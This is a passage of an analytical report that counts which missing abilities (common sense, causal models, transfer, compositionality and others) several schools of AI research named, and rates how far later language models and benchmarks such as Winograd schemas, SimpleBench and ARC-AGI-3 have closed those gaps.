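Reinforcement learning researchers paid the most attention to what an agent should do over a long life. Most of the tests that the other schools proposed begin when a researcher sets a problem and end when the system answers. The exceptions include learning-to-learn, which concerns how one task helps with the next, and Marcus's daughter, who chose her own problem when she climbed through the chair. A household robot that works for ten years has to keep its old skills while it learns new ones. It might also notice that doors keep delaying it and practise with handles when it has no other work. A test of how well it cleans one room would not show whether it can do these things.

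It is less clear whether human-level AI needs all these abilities. Engineers can choose a system's tasks, store its old training data and retrain it when the world changes, and a system maintained this way might do many jobs as well as a person. But the AI Impacts survey's threshold refers to unaided machines, and a machine may not count as unaided if engineers decide what it learns next. Engineers also can't prepare it for everything. A new employee spends the first few months learning how a particular office works, and much of that is knowledge nobody has written down.

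## Which gaps did nearly every school name?

To count how many schools named a gap, one has to decide when two authors meant the same thing, and authors sometimes used the same word for different things. Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy when people assume that two things are the same because they share a name. McCarthy and Russell both listed language, for example, but Russell meant English and the other languages people speak, while McCarthy meant a notation in which a program could record what it knows. McCarthy's list has no item on understanding English. Brooks wrote about robotic manipulation, and so did Davis and Marcus. Brooks wanted robots to have a better grip, but Davis and Marcus wanted a cleaning robot to know that it shouldn't put the cat away on a shelf.

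The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two things differ because their names do. Lake and colleagues wrote of "learning-to-learn", a term they took from a psychologist writing in 1949. Pearl (2019), in a later version of his list, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, wrote of "adaptability, or robustness", meaning the ability to cope with circumstances that nobody had programmed or trained a system for. Marcus wrote of a limited capacity for transfer. All three complained that systems could make little use of what they had learned once the task or the surroundings changed, so it is reasonable to count their terms as names for one ability.

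### The counting rule

An ability counts as named if a list's text describes it as something machines lack, even if it has no heading of its own. Lake and colleagues, for example, left language off their list of ingredients but wrote that machines lagged far behind people in it and that the full project of building human-like machines must have language "at its core". Tasks such as debugging a program don't count as abilities, and neither do engineering complaints, such as the difficulty of seeing why a network gave a certain answer.

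Each list has a strict and a generous reading. The strict reading counts an ability as named only if the author's description matches its definition. The generous reading also counts it if the author names something close to it or a task that clearly requires it.

The count is by school because some schools wrote more of the eleven lists than others. Critics of deep learning wrote four, while logicians wrote only two. If we counted lists, an ability named by all four critics and nobody else would score four. An ability named by one author in each of the four schools would also score four, although it has much wider support. Counting schools gives the first ability a score of one and the second a score of four. The drawback is that a single author is enough to count a whole school as naming an ability.

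An agreed gap is an ability that at least three schools name on the generous reading and at least two of those schools also name on the strict reading. All other gaps are little-shared.

### Causality, counted twice

Four lists all seem to be about causes, but their definitions of causality differed so much that they required quite different things of a machine.

McCarthy wrote that many questions about common sense knowledge were still unsolved, especially those about the effects of actions and other events. A program of the kind he had in mind might contain a rule that opening a tap fills the glass under it. The programmer supplies this rule, so the program doesn't have to discover what causes what. The hard part is stating such rules without also listing everything that might interfere and everything that stays the same.

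Sutton and Barto wanted agents to learn a model of their environment, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. A robot that has opened many taps can learn that the glass underneath usually fills. Because the robot opened the taps itself, it has learned something about the effects of its actions, not only which things tend to occur together. But the model may not cover actions the robot hasn't tried, and it need not represent why the glass filled.

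Lake and colleagues explicitly counted such models of the environment as causal. They were stricter about programs that generate images. Some neural networks could produce convincing handwritten digits, but the steps they took bore little resemblance to writing, so Lake and colleagues put them at the least causal end of a "causality spectrum". They considered their own program, which builds characters from pen strokes, more causal. They also wanted models that explain why certain features go together. Wings, feathers and flight, for example, share a deeper cause.

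Pearl wanted the most, since he asked for machines that could answer counterfactual questions, the top level of his ladder of causation. He accepted that planning programs learn about interventions by taking the actions available to them. In 2018 he wrote that machine learning systems based on statistics could not reason about actions. The 2019 version of that sentence added "novel" in brackets before "actions", which leaves more room for systems that learn from what they do.

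All four schools named causal models as missing, if a causal model is anything that predicts what will follow from an action. McCarthy named them for the logicians, Lake and colleagues for the cognitive scientists, Pearl for the critics, and Sutton and Barto for reinforcement learning. Only the critics (Pearl and Marcus) and the cognitive scientists (Lake and colleagues) asked for causal models under a narrower definition, which also requires a model to separate causes from things that merely occur together and to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

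### Fourteen abilities and four schools

The table below is this report's own count, made by applying the rule to the eleven lists. "Yes" means that at least one list from the school includes the ability on the strict reading. "Close" means that a list includes it only on the generous reading. Some decisions are debatable, and another reader would probably change a few cells.

| Ability | Logic-based AI | Cognitive science | Critics of deep learning | Reinforcement learning | Schools, strict | Schools, generous |
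|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding language | Close | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Planning with a model | Yes | Yes | Close | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Learning from few examples | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Transfer | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Causal models | Close | Yes | Yes | Close | 2 | 4 |
| Compositionality | – | Yes | Yes | Close | 2 | 3 |
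| Inventing larger actions to plan with | Close | Close | Close | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Continual learning | – | Close | Close | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Metareasoning | Close | Close | – | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Elaboration tolerance | Yes | Close | Close | – | 1 | 3 |
| Choosing one's own tasks | – | Close | Close | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Skilled handling of objects | – | – | Yes | – | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning about contexts | Yes | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

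The first seven abilities are agreed gaps, but common sense is the only one that every school names on the strict reading. Lake and colleagues seldom use the term, but they include common sense among the abilities that are still hard to understand computationally. What they call intuitive physics and intuitive psychology also fit the definition, because both are everyday knowledge about objects and people.

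Causal models and compositionality would not qualify on the strict reading alone. Reinforcement learning is rated "close" on compositionality because Lake and colleagues applied that term to goals and sub-goals as well as to objects and sentences. Russell asked for something similar, machines that build large actions out of small ones.

Among the logicians, McCarthy named planning as a gap, writing in 1996 that human-level intelligence requires reasoning about strategies of action. By 2015, Davis and Marcus thought planning was already largely understood in simple, predictable worlds, and that researchers also knew a great deal about more complicated ones. Some of the gap McCarthy described may therefore have closed by then.

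Twelve of the fourteen abilities reach three schools on the generous reading, but five of those twelve fail the requirement of two strict votes. In each of the five cases, one school named the ability fairly exactly and others complained about something similar. For instance, Anderson and Lebiere mentioned that neural networks overwrite old knowledge, but only as one reason for a low grade on using large amounts of knowledge. Pearl mentioned "life-long learning", but he was thinking of systems that fail when conditions change.

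Any of the five would become an agreed gap if one more school had named it under the strict count, and two of the decisions about what to count were especially close. McCarthy wanted introspection partly so that programs could evaluate how they used their thinking time, which is nearly metareasoning.

The other close decision concerns Russell's most important gap, which was how to invent larger actions. Davis and Marcus considered relating descriptions of the same activity at different levels a largely unsolved problem. If the row had been called "planning on several levels", the logicians would have supplied a second strict vote and made it an agreed gap. But Russell's complaint was narrower, because it concerned inventing the larger actions and not planning with them.

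The count therefore partly measures how broad a label is. Common sense has no agreed precise definition, so it can cover the uses of a barometer, an infant's surprise at a vanishing ball and the best surface for a roller-skate race. Elaboration tolerance is one author's technical term. People show something like it when they switch to a new goal in Frostbite, or when they are told what a "schmister" is and can immediately say whether they have one, but Lake and colleagues used the first example, and Marcus the second, to make other points.

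An empty cell doesn't mean that a school thought the ability was unimportant. McCarthy indicated that his list was incomplete, as did Lake and colleagues. Researchers also had little reason to list what their own methods already did. A logical formula consists of parts combined by exact rules, so the logicians had a form of compositionality from the start. Programmers wrote knowledge into the logicians' systems as sentences, which is probably why the logicians didn't complain that machines needed too many examples.

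### The AI Impacts collection

AI Impacts published its collection of arguments in August 2019, before Chollet's paper and Russell's book. Its researchers started from well-known criticisms, searched for more and asked colleagues for suggestions. They included arguments that sounded plausible or that they believed other researchers took seriously. They sometimes cited a work in support of an argument even if its author never claimed that current methods would fall short. A citation there is therefore weaker evidence than a strict vote in the table above.

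The collection names six "commonly-cited" capacities. One of its sources for compositionality is a 1988 paper, older than any of the eleven lists, in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized the neural networks of the time.

| Capacity | Authors cited |
|---|---|
| Causal models | Lake and colleagues; Marcus; Pearl |
| Compositionality | Fodor and Pylyshyn; Marcus, in an earlier book; Lake and Baroni |
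| Symbolic rules | Marcus |
| Hierarchical structure | Marcus |
| Transfer learning | Marcus; Lake and colleagues |
| Common sense understanding | Brooks; Davis and Marcus |

Four of the six are also agreed gaps: causal models, compositionality, transfer and common sense. For causal models, AI Impacts cited only cognitive scientists and critics of deep learning, the same two schools found under the narrow definition. It also treated learning-to-learn as a form of transfer.

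Of the other three agreed gaps, the collection includes learning from few examples only as a separate argument about "data hunger". Language has no entry of its own but appears in the descriptions of three capacities. Planning is absent, probably because two of its three strict votes come from McCarthy and the reinforcement learning lists, which AI Impacts didn't cite.

Marcus wrote or co-wrote a source for each of the six capacities, and he is the only author cited for two of them. Without his work, transfer would be supported only by Lake and colleagues, and common sense only by Brooks. A capacity can look widely cited in a collection like this because one critic wrote about it often.

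### How independent was the agreement?

The same problem could affect the count of schools, since Marcus wrote lists in two of them. Russell's place in the reinforcement learning school is also doubtful. One way to check is to leave out certain lists and apply the rule again.

| Lists left out | Agreed gaps lost |
|---|---|
| Russell | None |
| Marcus; Davis and Marcus | Compositionality |
| Marcus; Davis and Marcus; Russell | Compositionality, language |
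| Lake and colleagues | Compositionality, causal models |

Compositionality has the weakest support of the seven gaps, because on the strict reading only Marcus and Lake et al. named it. Both cited Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, so they may have been repeating one older argument. Transfer and learning from few examples would also be in doubt without Lake et al., because Anderson and Lebiere would then be the only ones representing cognitive science, and they named only loosely related weaknesses.

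These researchers also read one another's work. Lake and colleagues cited Davis and Marcus when they wrote that neural networks rarely generalize easily to new tasks, and Marcus cited Lake's work when he wrote that networks need too much data. Marcus also noted that Chollet had made quite similar points in a 2017 book, and he thanked both Chollet and Davis for comments. On planning, Lake and colleagues credited Sutton with the idea that a model can generate practice for a model-free system. Their agreement therefore adds less than it would if they had reached the same conclusions separately, though they may have examined the evidence and agreed for good reasons.

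The lists often relied on the same evidence, too. Marcus drew on DeepMind's Atari system and on PhysNet, a network that predicted whether towers of blocks would fall, as did Lake and colleagues. If these systems were a poor guide to what larger networks could do, several lists would have been wrong for the same reason.

McCarthy's list is the best check on this because its first version dates from 1996, long before deep learning became popular, so he could not have been reacting to deep learning's failures. The list includes common sense and planning on a strict reading, and causal models on a generous one. Neither of the logicians' lists names learning from few examples, transfer or compositionality, so support for these three gaps comes from the other schools, mostly from lists written in response to neural networks.

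Some of those complaints were much older than the networks of 2018. Chauvet connects Marcus's point about hierarchy with the debates of the late 1980s, when researchers worked with much smaller networks. The complaint had therefore persisted through at least one major change in the technology. It still came mainly from people who thought minds work with symbols and rules and had expected neural networks to have this weakness from the beginning.

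The people who named common sense as a gap were a more varied group. Davis and Marcus trace the idea that translation programs need knowledge of the world to a 1960 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In 1988, according to Chauvet, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made the lack of everyday knowledge a central criticism of symbolic AI. McCarthy defended symbolic AI but considered the same lack one of its main unsolved problems. Brooks, who had built robots without stored descriptions of the world, also thought machines needed common sense. These authors disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine, so a shared preference for one method can't explain why they all named this gap.

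## Where did the lists diverge?

Seven of the fourteen missing abilities were named by few schools, and on the strict reading by only one each. The logicians named elaboration tolerance and reasoning about contexts. Reinforcement learning researchers named continual learning, metareasoning, choosing one's own tasks and inventing larger actions to plan with. The critics of deep learning named skilled handling of objects.

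The lists often diverged because the researchers used different methods. A logic-based program stores each fact as a separate sentence, so adding a fact doesn't damage the others, and logicians had no reason to list the overwriting of old knowledge as a problem. McCarthy ran into elaboration tolerance and contexts while writing down facts for a program, which nobody does for a neural network. Metareasoning, which includes deciding how long to think, hardly comes up for a network that labels photographs, because the network does the same number of calculations for every photograph.

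Other omissions probably reflect what people studied. Brooks had been programming robot hands since 1977, while most of the other researchers worked on reading, reasoning or games, which make little use of a body.

In a few cases, the other schools may have seen no obstacle. A programmer can give a planning program ready-made actions such as "fly to Boston", and an engineer can decide which tasks a system should practise. Researchers who are content to provide this help have no reason to list these abilities as missing. Russell, like Sutton and Barto, wanted machines that could work without this help.

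### Which gap lay beneath the rest?

Researchers who listed the same missing abilities disagreed about which problem caused the others. McCarthy thought the underlying problem was that no one can say in advance which facts will be relevant. Lake and colleagues thought it was that machines recognized patterns instead of building models, and Marcus thought it was that networks failed on cases unlike their training data.

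Suppose a delivery robot reaches a door with a "wet paint" sign and pushes it open with the parcel. Marcus would say the robot had met nothing like this in training and lacked rules that hold for any door and any sign. Lake would say it had no model of what paint does to a parcel, or of what the person who put up the sign wanted. McCarthy's diagnosis applies even to a robot that knows all about paint, because the robot still has to notice that paint matters to this delivery when nobody has listed it as something that might.

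These diagnoses lead to different expectations. If Lake and his co-authors were right, Marcus's problem should shrink once machines build good models, because a model of paint also applies to doors the robot has never seen. But McCarthy's problem might get worse, because a robot that knows more must search through more facts to find the relevant one.

Lake and colleagues treated their ingredients as the foundation for other abilities because infants understand objects and people before they learn to talk or play games. They argued that the earlier an ability appears, the more likely later learning is to depend on it, whether infants are born with the ability or learn it. But this is evidence about children, and machines have acquired abilities in a very different order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably recognize a cat in a photograph.

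In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to map the dependencies between abilities explicitly. They wanted to find "canaries", abilities whose arrival would warn that several others might soon follow. They proposed asking experts what AI still lacks, turning the answers into milestones, and bringing experts together to connect the milestones with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the candidate canaries.

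To try this out, they used 34 milestones from interviews Cremer had conducted about the limits of deep learning. In one part of their map, forming abstract concepts helps a system reason about things it can't observe, which in turn helps it reason about causes. They arrived at three candidates.

| Candidate | What it means | What it might make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement | Separating an input into its parts and attaching reusable symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
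| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge, recognizing where it applies and reusing it | Continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

The map doesn't settle the disagreement, because each candidate resembles something that a different school cared about. Marcus thought his networks lacked variable binding, because they could repeat even numbers but not odd ones. Flexible memory would help with the overwriting that worried Sutton and Barto. It would also help a system reinterpret what it knows without retraining from scratch, which is close to elaboration tolerance. Unobservables include intentions, which are central to the intuitive psychology that Lake and his co-authors described.

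The map is also weak evidence about what depends on what, because the experts supplied only the list of limitations, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows themselves. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, their earlier version of the work, presented at a workshop in 2020, used the same 34 milestones but found only two candidates, without positing unobservables. It warned that the results had "limited validity" and called the map one of many possible ones.

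A panel of experts might not have done much better. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) write in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* that researchers need the core abilities to build a complete AI system, but can't know exactly which abilities are core until they have built one. They proposed working on both at once and accepting some wasted effort.

### Did the gaps require new ideas?

The interviews themselves are better evidence about another disagreement, over how to close the gaps. Cremer spoke to 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3: eight machine learning researchers, seven other computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Each conversation lasted 30 to 60 minutes and included questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do.

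Cremer asked experts what deep learning still lacked to perform like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. This target is narrower than AI Impacts' threshold because it leaves out cost and physical skill, which may be why the 34 milestones don't mention robot hands. The milestones include continual learning and self-directed exploration, so experts outside the reinforcement learning school were perhaps more worried about these than the eleven lists suggest. But Cremer published the answers anonymously and didn't report how many people gave each one.

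The experts named 40 limitations, some of which overlap because Cremer kept each person's own terms. Everyone agreed that deep learning was useful, and the optimists accepted that it had limitations. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about how many limitations there were and how hard they would be to overcome. For example, pessimists took networks' trouble with grammar as a sign that some insight was missing. Optimists thought either that deep learning would eventually handle grammar or that intelligence didn't require it.

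Optimists were impressed by how well networks handled new test data and found useful features without being given human knowledge of the subject. They thought larger networks with more data might develop new skills, such as reasoning and planning. Some found it plausible that researchers had already made all the basic discoveries. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute".

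Pessimists often drew on what they knew about animal intelligence. They expected researchers to need new algorithms, because deep learning seemed to require disproportionately more data for every new feature. They thought past success was a poor guide, since researchers might already have found the easiest applications. They also doubted that trial and error would lead to a goal nobody had defined well.

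Both sides thought their own position took better account of uncertainty. One optimist argued that some plausible views of the world give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. On this argument, someone who puts the chance at only 0.1% must be almost certain that those views are wrong, yet such people usually insist that the future of AI is hard to predict.

Cremer identified five questions that optimists and pessimists answered differently. The last column below, which isn't part of the study, gives the agreed gap closest to each question.

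| Topic | Question | Closest agreed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do current networks form abstract representations effectively? | Compositionality |
| Generalization | Is networks' ability to generalize a reason for optimism? | Transfer |
| Explanatory models | Does human-level AI need compact causal models, and can deep learning build them? | Causal models |
| Emergence of planning | Will long-term, hierarchical planning develop if the training environment is complex enough? | Planning with a model |
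| Intervention | Can deep learning learn by acting in a complex real environment, and does it have to? | Causal models |

Four of the seven gaps that most schools named appear in this table. Of the seven that few schools named, only inventing larger actions comes close to appearing, because the question about planning concerned planning at several levels. Researchers therefore disagreed most about how to fill the gaps that most schools named.

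Part of this pattern probably comes from the method. Cremer looked for issues that both sides raised, and people are more likely to raise a well-known problem. Four schools could agree that machines lacked causal models while disagreeing about whether larger networks would acquire them. If many schools named a gap, that is evidence that it was real at the time, but much weaker evidence that it would be hard to close.

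Cremer suggested that pessimists choose tasks that would make them more optimistic if a machine succeeded, and that optimists then attempt those tasks with deep learning. Both sides would at least have to say in advance what would change their minds.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who wrote one of the lists, also made the best-known argument against building human knowledge into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he used four examples to argue that general methods that make use of more computing power had worked best over 70 years of AI research.

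| Field | What researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, together with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical methods, and later deep learning |
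| Vision | Edges, cylinders and other hand-designed features | Deep learning |

Sutton's explanation was that computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Suppose a team builds expert knowledge into a program, and this helps as much as eight times the computing power would. A rival program has no such knowledge but improves whenever it gets a faster computer. If computing power doubles every two years, the rival catches up after three doublings, or six years. This assumes that the first program can't make equally good use of the faster computers. Sutton thought this was usually true, because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. A typical research project ends long before the six years are over, so the team sees only the early advantage.

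Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He wrote that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Objects and agents are the subject matter of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, so this is almost a direct rejection of building in what Lake and colleagues described. Sutton didn't deny that a machine needs to understand objects, but he wanted it to learn about them for itself.

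Six days later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successful systems had moved human effort elsewhere rather than removing it. People still had to design a suitable network for most problems, choose how to train it and label the training images. He thought that people built in knowledge just as much by labelling millions of images, so that a network might learn how colours change with the light, as by programming the rule directly.

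He also objected to the resources required. Some data sets contained billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and only very large companies could afford to train on them. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20. Some computer architects also reported that the doubling time for a single chip's computing power was lengthening from one year to twenty. At that slower rate, computing power would only double over two decades, instead of growing about a millionfold. Brooks concluded that researchers should compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity.

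Brooks was right that people were still involved in the process. This weakens Sutton's argument only a little, because Sutton wanted people to put their ingenuity into general methods. If one design can serve a thousand tasks, the human effort per task is small. The objection about chips is incomplete because Sutton's claim was about the price of computation, which can keep falling even when individual chips improve slowly. Developers can also use more chips.

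Sutton's history has a different weakness, because in all four of its fields a program could measure its own success easily and often. Chess and Go have exact rules, and speech and image recognition have large collections of examples with known answers. McCarthy's examples had neither, so success in those four fields didn't show that search and learning would also work for everyday common sense.

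Sutton's other work shows that he thought researchers needed more than larger computers, although *The Bitter Lesson* is easy to read as saying otherwise. He and Barto had published their list of unsolved problems the year before that essay. In 2022, Sutton and colleagues set out twelve steps of further research, starting with how a very simple system could keep learning while the world changes. They still considered it unclear how a machine should plan effectively with an approximate model. They also gave low priority to training sets labelled by people, for the same reason as other human knowledge.

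Whether machines need built-in knowledge is a separate question from whether researchers need new ideas. Sutton rejected built-in knowledge but thought many ideas were missing. Some of Cremer's optimists thought AI might need neither.

### How much structure should a machine start with?

The journal that published Lake and colleagues' article also printed 27 commentaries on it, including one from DeepMind. In *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) agreed with the whole list of ingredients, including the need for models, but wanted to add autonomy. They meant that agents should build their own models and learn to use them, with as little hand engineering as possible.

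They reasoned that nobody has a ready-made formal model for most of the real world. Lake's handwriting program had the idea of a stroke built in, but it is much harder to say what the equivalent would be for a family argument or a badly organized office.

This commentary's 19 authors included Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who also wrote one of the reinforcement learning lists. They agreed with the cognitive scientists about which abilities were missing but preferred a different remedy.

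Lake and colleagues expected future networks to gain some of their structure from their designers or from earlier learning on related tasks. They didn't insist on hand engineering either, so their disagreement with DeepMind was mostly about emphasis. The wider dispute over innate structure, meaning whatever is present before learning starts, was sharper.

Image recognition networks show what such structure can do. If each of the 10,000 units in a layer connects to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image, the layer has 100 million weights to learn, and what it learns about cats in the top left corner doesn't help it recognize cats in the bottom right. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image. A 3-by-3-pixel filter has nine weights, and once it has learned to detect an edge in one place, it can detect the same edge anywhere.

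The designers of convolutional networks built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. This was Brooks's first argument against Sutton, and he guessed that making a network learn the idea would increase the computation needed for training by several orders of magnitude. But Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision networks still made. They disagreed about how much initial structure a machine should have, not whether it should have any, and a rule about positions in an image is far simpler than a theory of what people want.

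The oldest version of the dispute concerns language. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and say "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule depends on how the clauses fit together, not on word order. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, think children can learn such rules only because they are born with a preference for them.

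Standard neural networks have no such preference and learn whatever grammar they have from large amounts of text. If they learn English grammar well, a learner can succeed without being born with rules about clauses. That would weaken the case for building such rules into machines, but we could conclude less about children, who hear far fewer words. A fair test has to use sentences for which the two rules give different answers, because the simpler rule gives the right answer for most ordinary sentences.

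Even if human babies start with a great deal of knowledge, engineers may not have to build it into machines. Evolution produced that knowledge without a designer, through an enormous amount of trial and error. The optimist who spoke of "evolutionary amounts of compute" had this in mind, and it fits Sutton's view that search can discover what people would otherwise build in. Brooks doubted that a machine could do the same at an affordable price, and by 2019 no one had tried with more than a small fraction of the computing power that developers would use over the next few years.

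## What became of the gaps that most schools named?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words in 2020, and companies have since trained much larger models on far more text. We can therefore check most of the lists' claims about the limits of neural networks.

The outcome rating has three levels: met in ordinary use, met on tests but unreliable outside them, and still open. It starts with a test that the list's author proposed or described, or the closest later version of that test. If no system has passed, the gap is still open. If one has, the rating depends on how well systems do work that people give them in ordinary use, because developers can train for a test's fixed form and known answers. Brooks had made a similar point about exams.

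| Agreed gap | Test | First passed | Rating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Winograd schemas | 2019 | Met on tests but unreliable outside them |
| Understanding language | School science questions | 2019 | Met in ordinary use |
| Causal models | Games with undisclosed rules | 2026 | Met on tests but unreliable outside them |
| Learning from few examples | New words explained once | 2020 | Met in ordinary use |
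| Transfer | Games with undisclosed rules | 2026 | Met on tests but unreliable outside them |
| Compositionality | Lake and Baroni's commands | 2022 | Met in ordinary use |
| Planning with a model | Games learned without the rules | 2019 | Met on tests but unreliable outside them |

The three abilities with the highest rating came into ordinary use from late 2022, when chatbots became popular. Another reader might rate common sense one step higher or learning from few examples one step lower.

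### Common sense and language

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with pairs of nearly identical sentences. One well-known pair begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used one in the 1970s. Statistics about which words usually occur together should help a program little, since both sentences contain almost the same words. The program seems to need the knowledge that a large object won't fit into a smaller one.

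Guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, gives a score of 50%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the standard collection of questions scored 57.1% in 2018, and that a language model called RoBERTa reached 90.1% a year later, about the same as people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues accepted that machines had passed the test. Davis and Marcus had both listed common sense as missing.

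RoBERTa's success on Levesque's original schemas didn't necessarily mean that machines now had common sense. RoBERTa had been trained on about 40,000 similar problems, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had paid people to write. Sakaguchi's team filtered out the problems that simple word associations could solve. On those that remained, RoBERTa scored 79% and people 94%. Some of its success on the original schemas may therefore have come from word associations that Levesque had failed to exclude.

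Later tests use trick questions, which look like a familiar type of problem but have a different answer. SimpleBench has about 200 of them. In one, somebody puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries. Test-takers get the average number of cubes added per minute and have to work out how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. It looks like algebra, but the answer is zero because the ice has melted. People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025. Models have improved so much since then that they have probably closed the remaining seven-point gap.

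These results make it hard to argue that machines have no common sense. People ask chatbots about leases, recipes and quarrels with neighbours, and the answers usually take account of things the question left out, even though nobody could have prepared a model for each of these conversations.

The best reason for doubt is that common sense matters most in rare cases, as Davis and Marcus suspected, and cases used in a well-known test don't stay rare. Once a type of trick question is famous, developers can train models on it. McCarthy's barometer problem, which asks how to find a building's height with a barometer, has the same weakness. A chatbot can list all the unusual answers, including offering the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the height, but the story probably appeared many times in its training data.

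Results on tasks that nobody designed as a test give some support to this doubt. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on easier tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An office task depends on many facts that the person asking doesn't think to mention, which is the situation McCarthy described. Weak common sense may explain the difference, but the employees' tasks may also have been technically harder. The evidence is barely enough to keep common sense at the middle rating.

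Language is an easier case. Russell's question about the best surface for a roller-skate race came from the kind of science exam children take. In September 2019, a month before his book came out, the Allen Institute for AI announced that its program Aristo had correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade exam. Chatbots can now discuss almost any text a user gives them.

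Lake and colleagues had argued that words get part of their meaning from an earlier understanding of objects and people. There was still some evidence for this in 2023. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Melanie Mitchell wrote that systems combining images and text were poor at visual common sense and made errors people wouldn't make. But her criticism is about how language connects with vision, so it hardly affects the rating for reading and writing, which models had learned to do well without any early experience of physical objects.

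None of the lists included the remedy that worked, which was to train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Russell came closest when he suggested that a machine could pick up everyday facts by reading, but he thought it would need a stock of facts to start with, and GPT-3 didn't. The logicians had hoped to write the knowledge down, and the cognitive scientists had wanted to start with what infants know.

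### Causal models

Anyone can now ask a language model a causal question in English, but it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training data.

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of two variables at a time, such as a place's altitude and its temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 answered correctly for 97% of the pairs and did better than statistical programs that had the measurements. People would use the names too, but an answer based on names repeats a causal fact that somebody else discovered.

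Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced the variables' names with letters, told models which variables were correlated, and asked whether one must cause another. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, C can't be the cause of both, because a common cause would normally make them correlated. Seventeen models did little better than guessing. Extra training on such problems raised the scores considerably, but they fell again when the researchers changed the letters or reworded the questions.

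Another of Jin's tests had about 10,000 questions covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation. Each question gave the causal diagram and the probabilities, so a correct answer required only Pearl's method and some arithmetic. GPT-4 got 62% right, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on questions where invented words replaced the real variables. Instructions that took it through Pearl's method step by step raised the score to 70%. Counterfactual questions remained the hardest.

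GPT-4 is now an old model, and the best evidence from 2026 concerns interventions. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on Chollet's puzzles, launched an interactive version called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. There are no names to recognize, so the player has to try actions and watch what changes.

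ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed the first time they played. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in a second set-up with better memory. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It described the games in short logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

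Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made this way of working compulsory. Their set-up has a model do three things:

- write the rules of the game as a computer program
- check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far
- plan its moves by running the program

With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Zeng and colleagues used stronger settings to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the better score, so the comparison somewhat overstates their method's benefit. Still, the difference is too large to come mainly from the reruns.

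A program like this is a causal model in the narrow sense that it separates the effects of the player's actions from events that merely happen at the same time, and it can be used to answer counterfactual questions. For example, to find out what would have happened if the player had gone left on move ten, one can return the program to move nine and run it again with the player going left.

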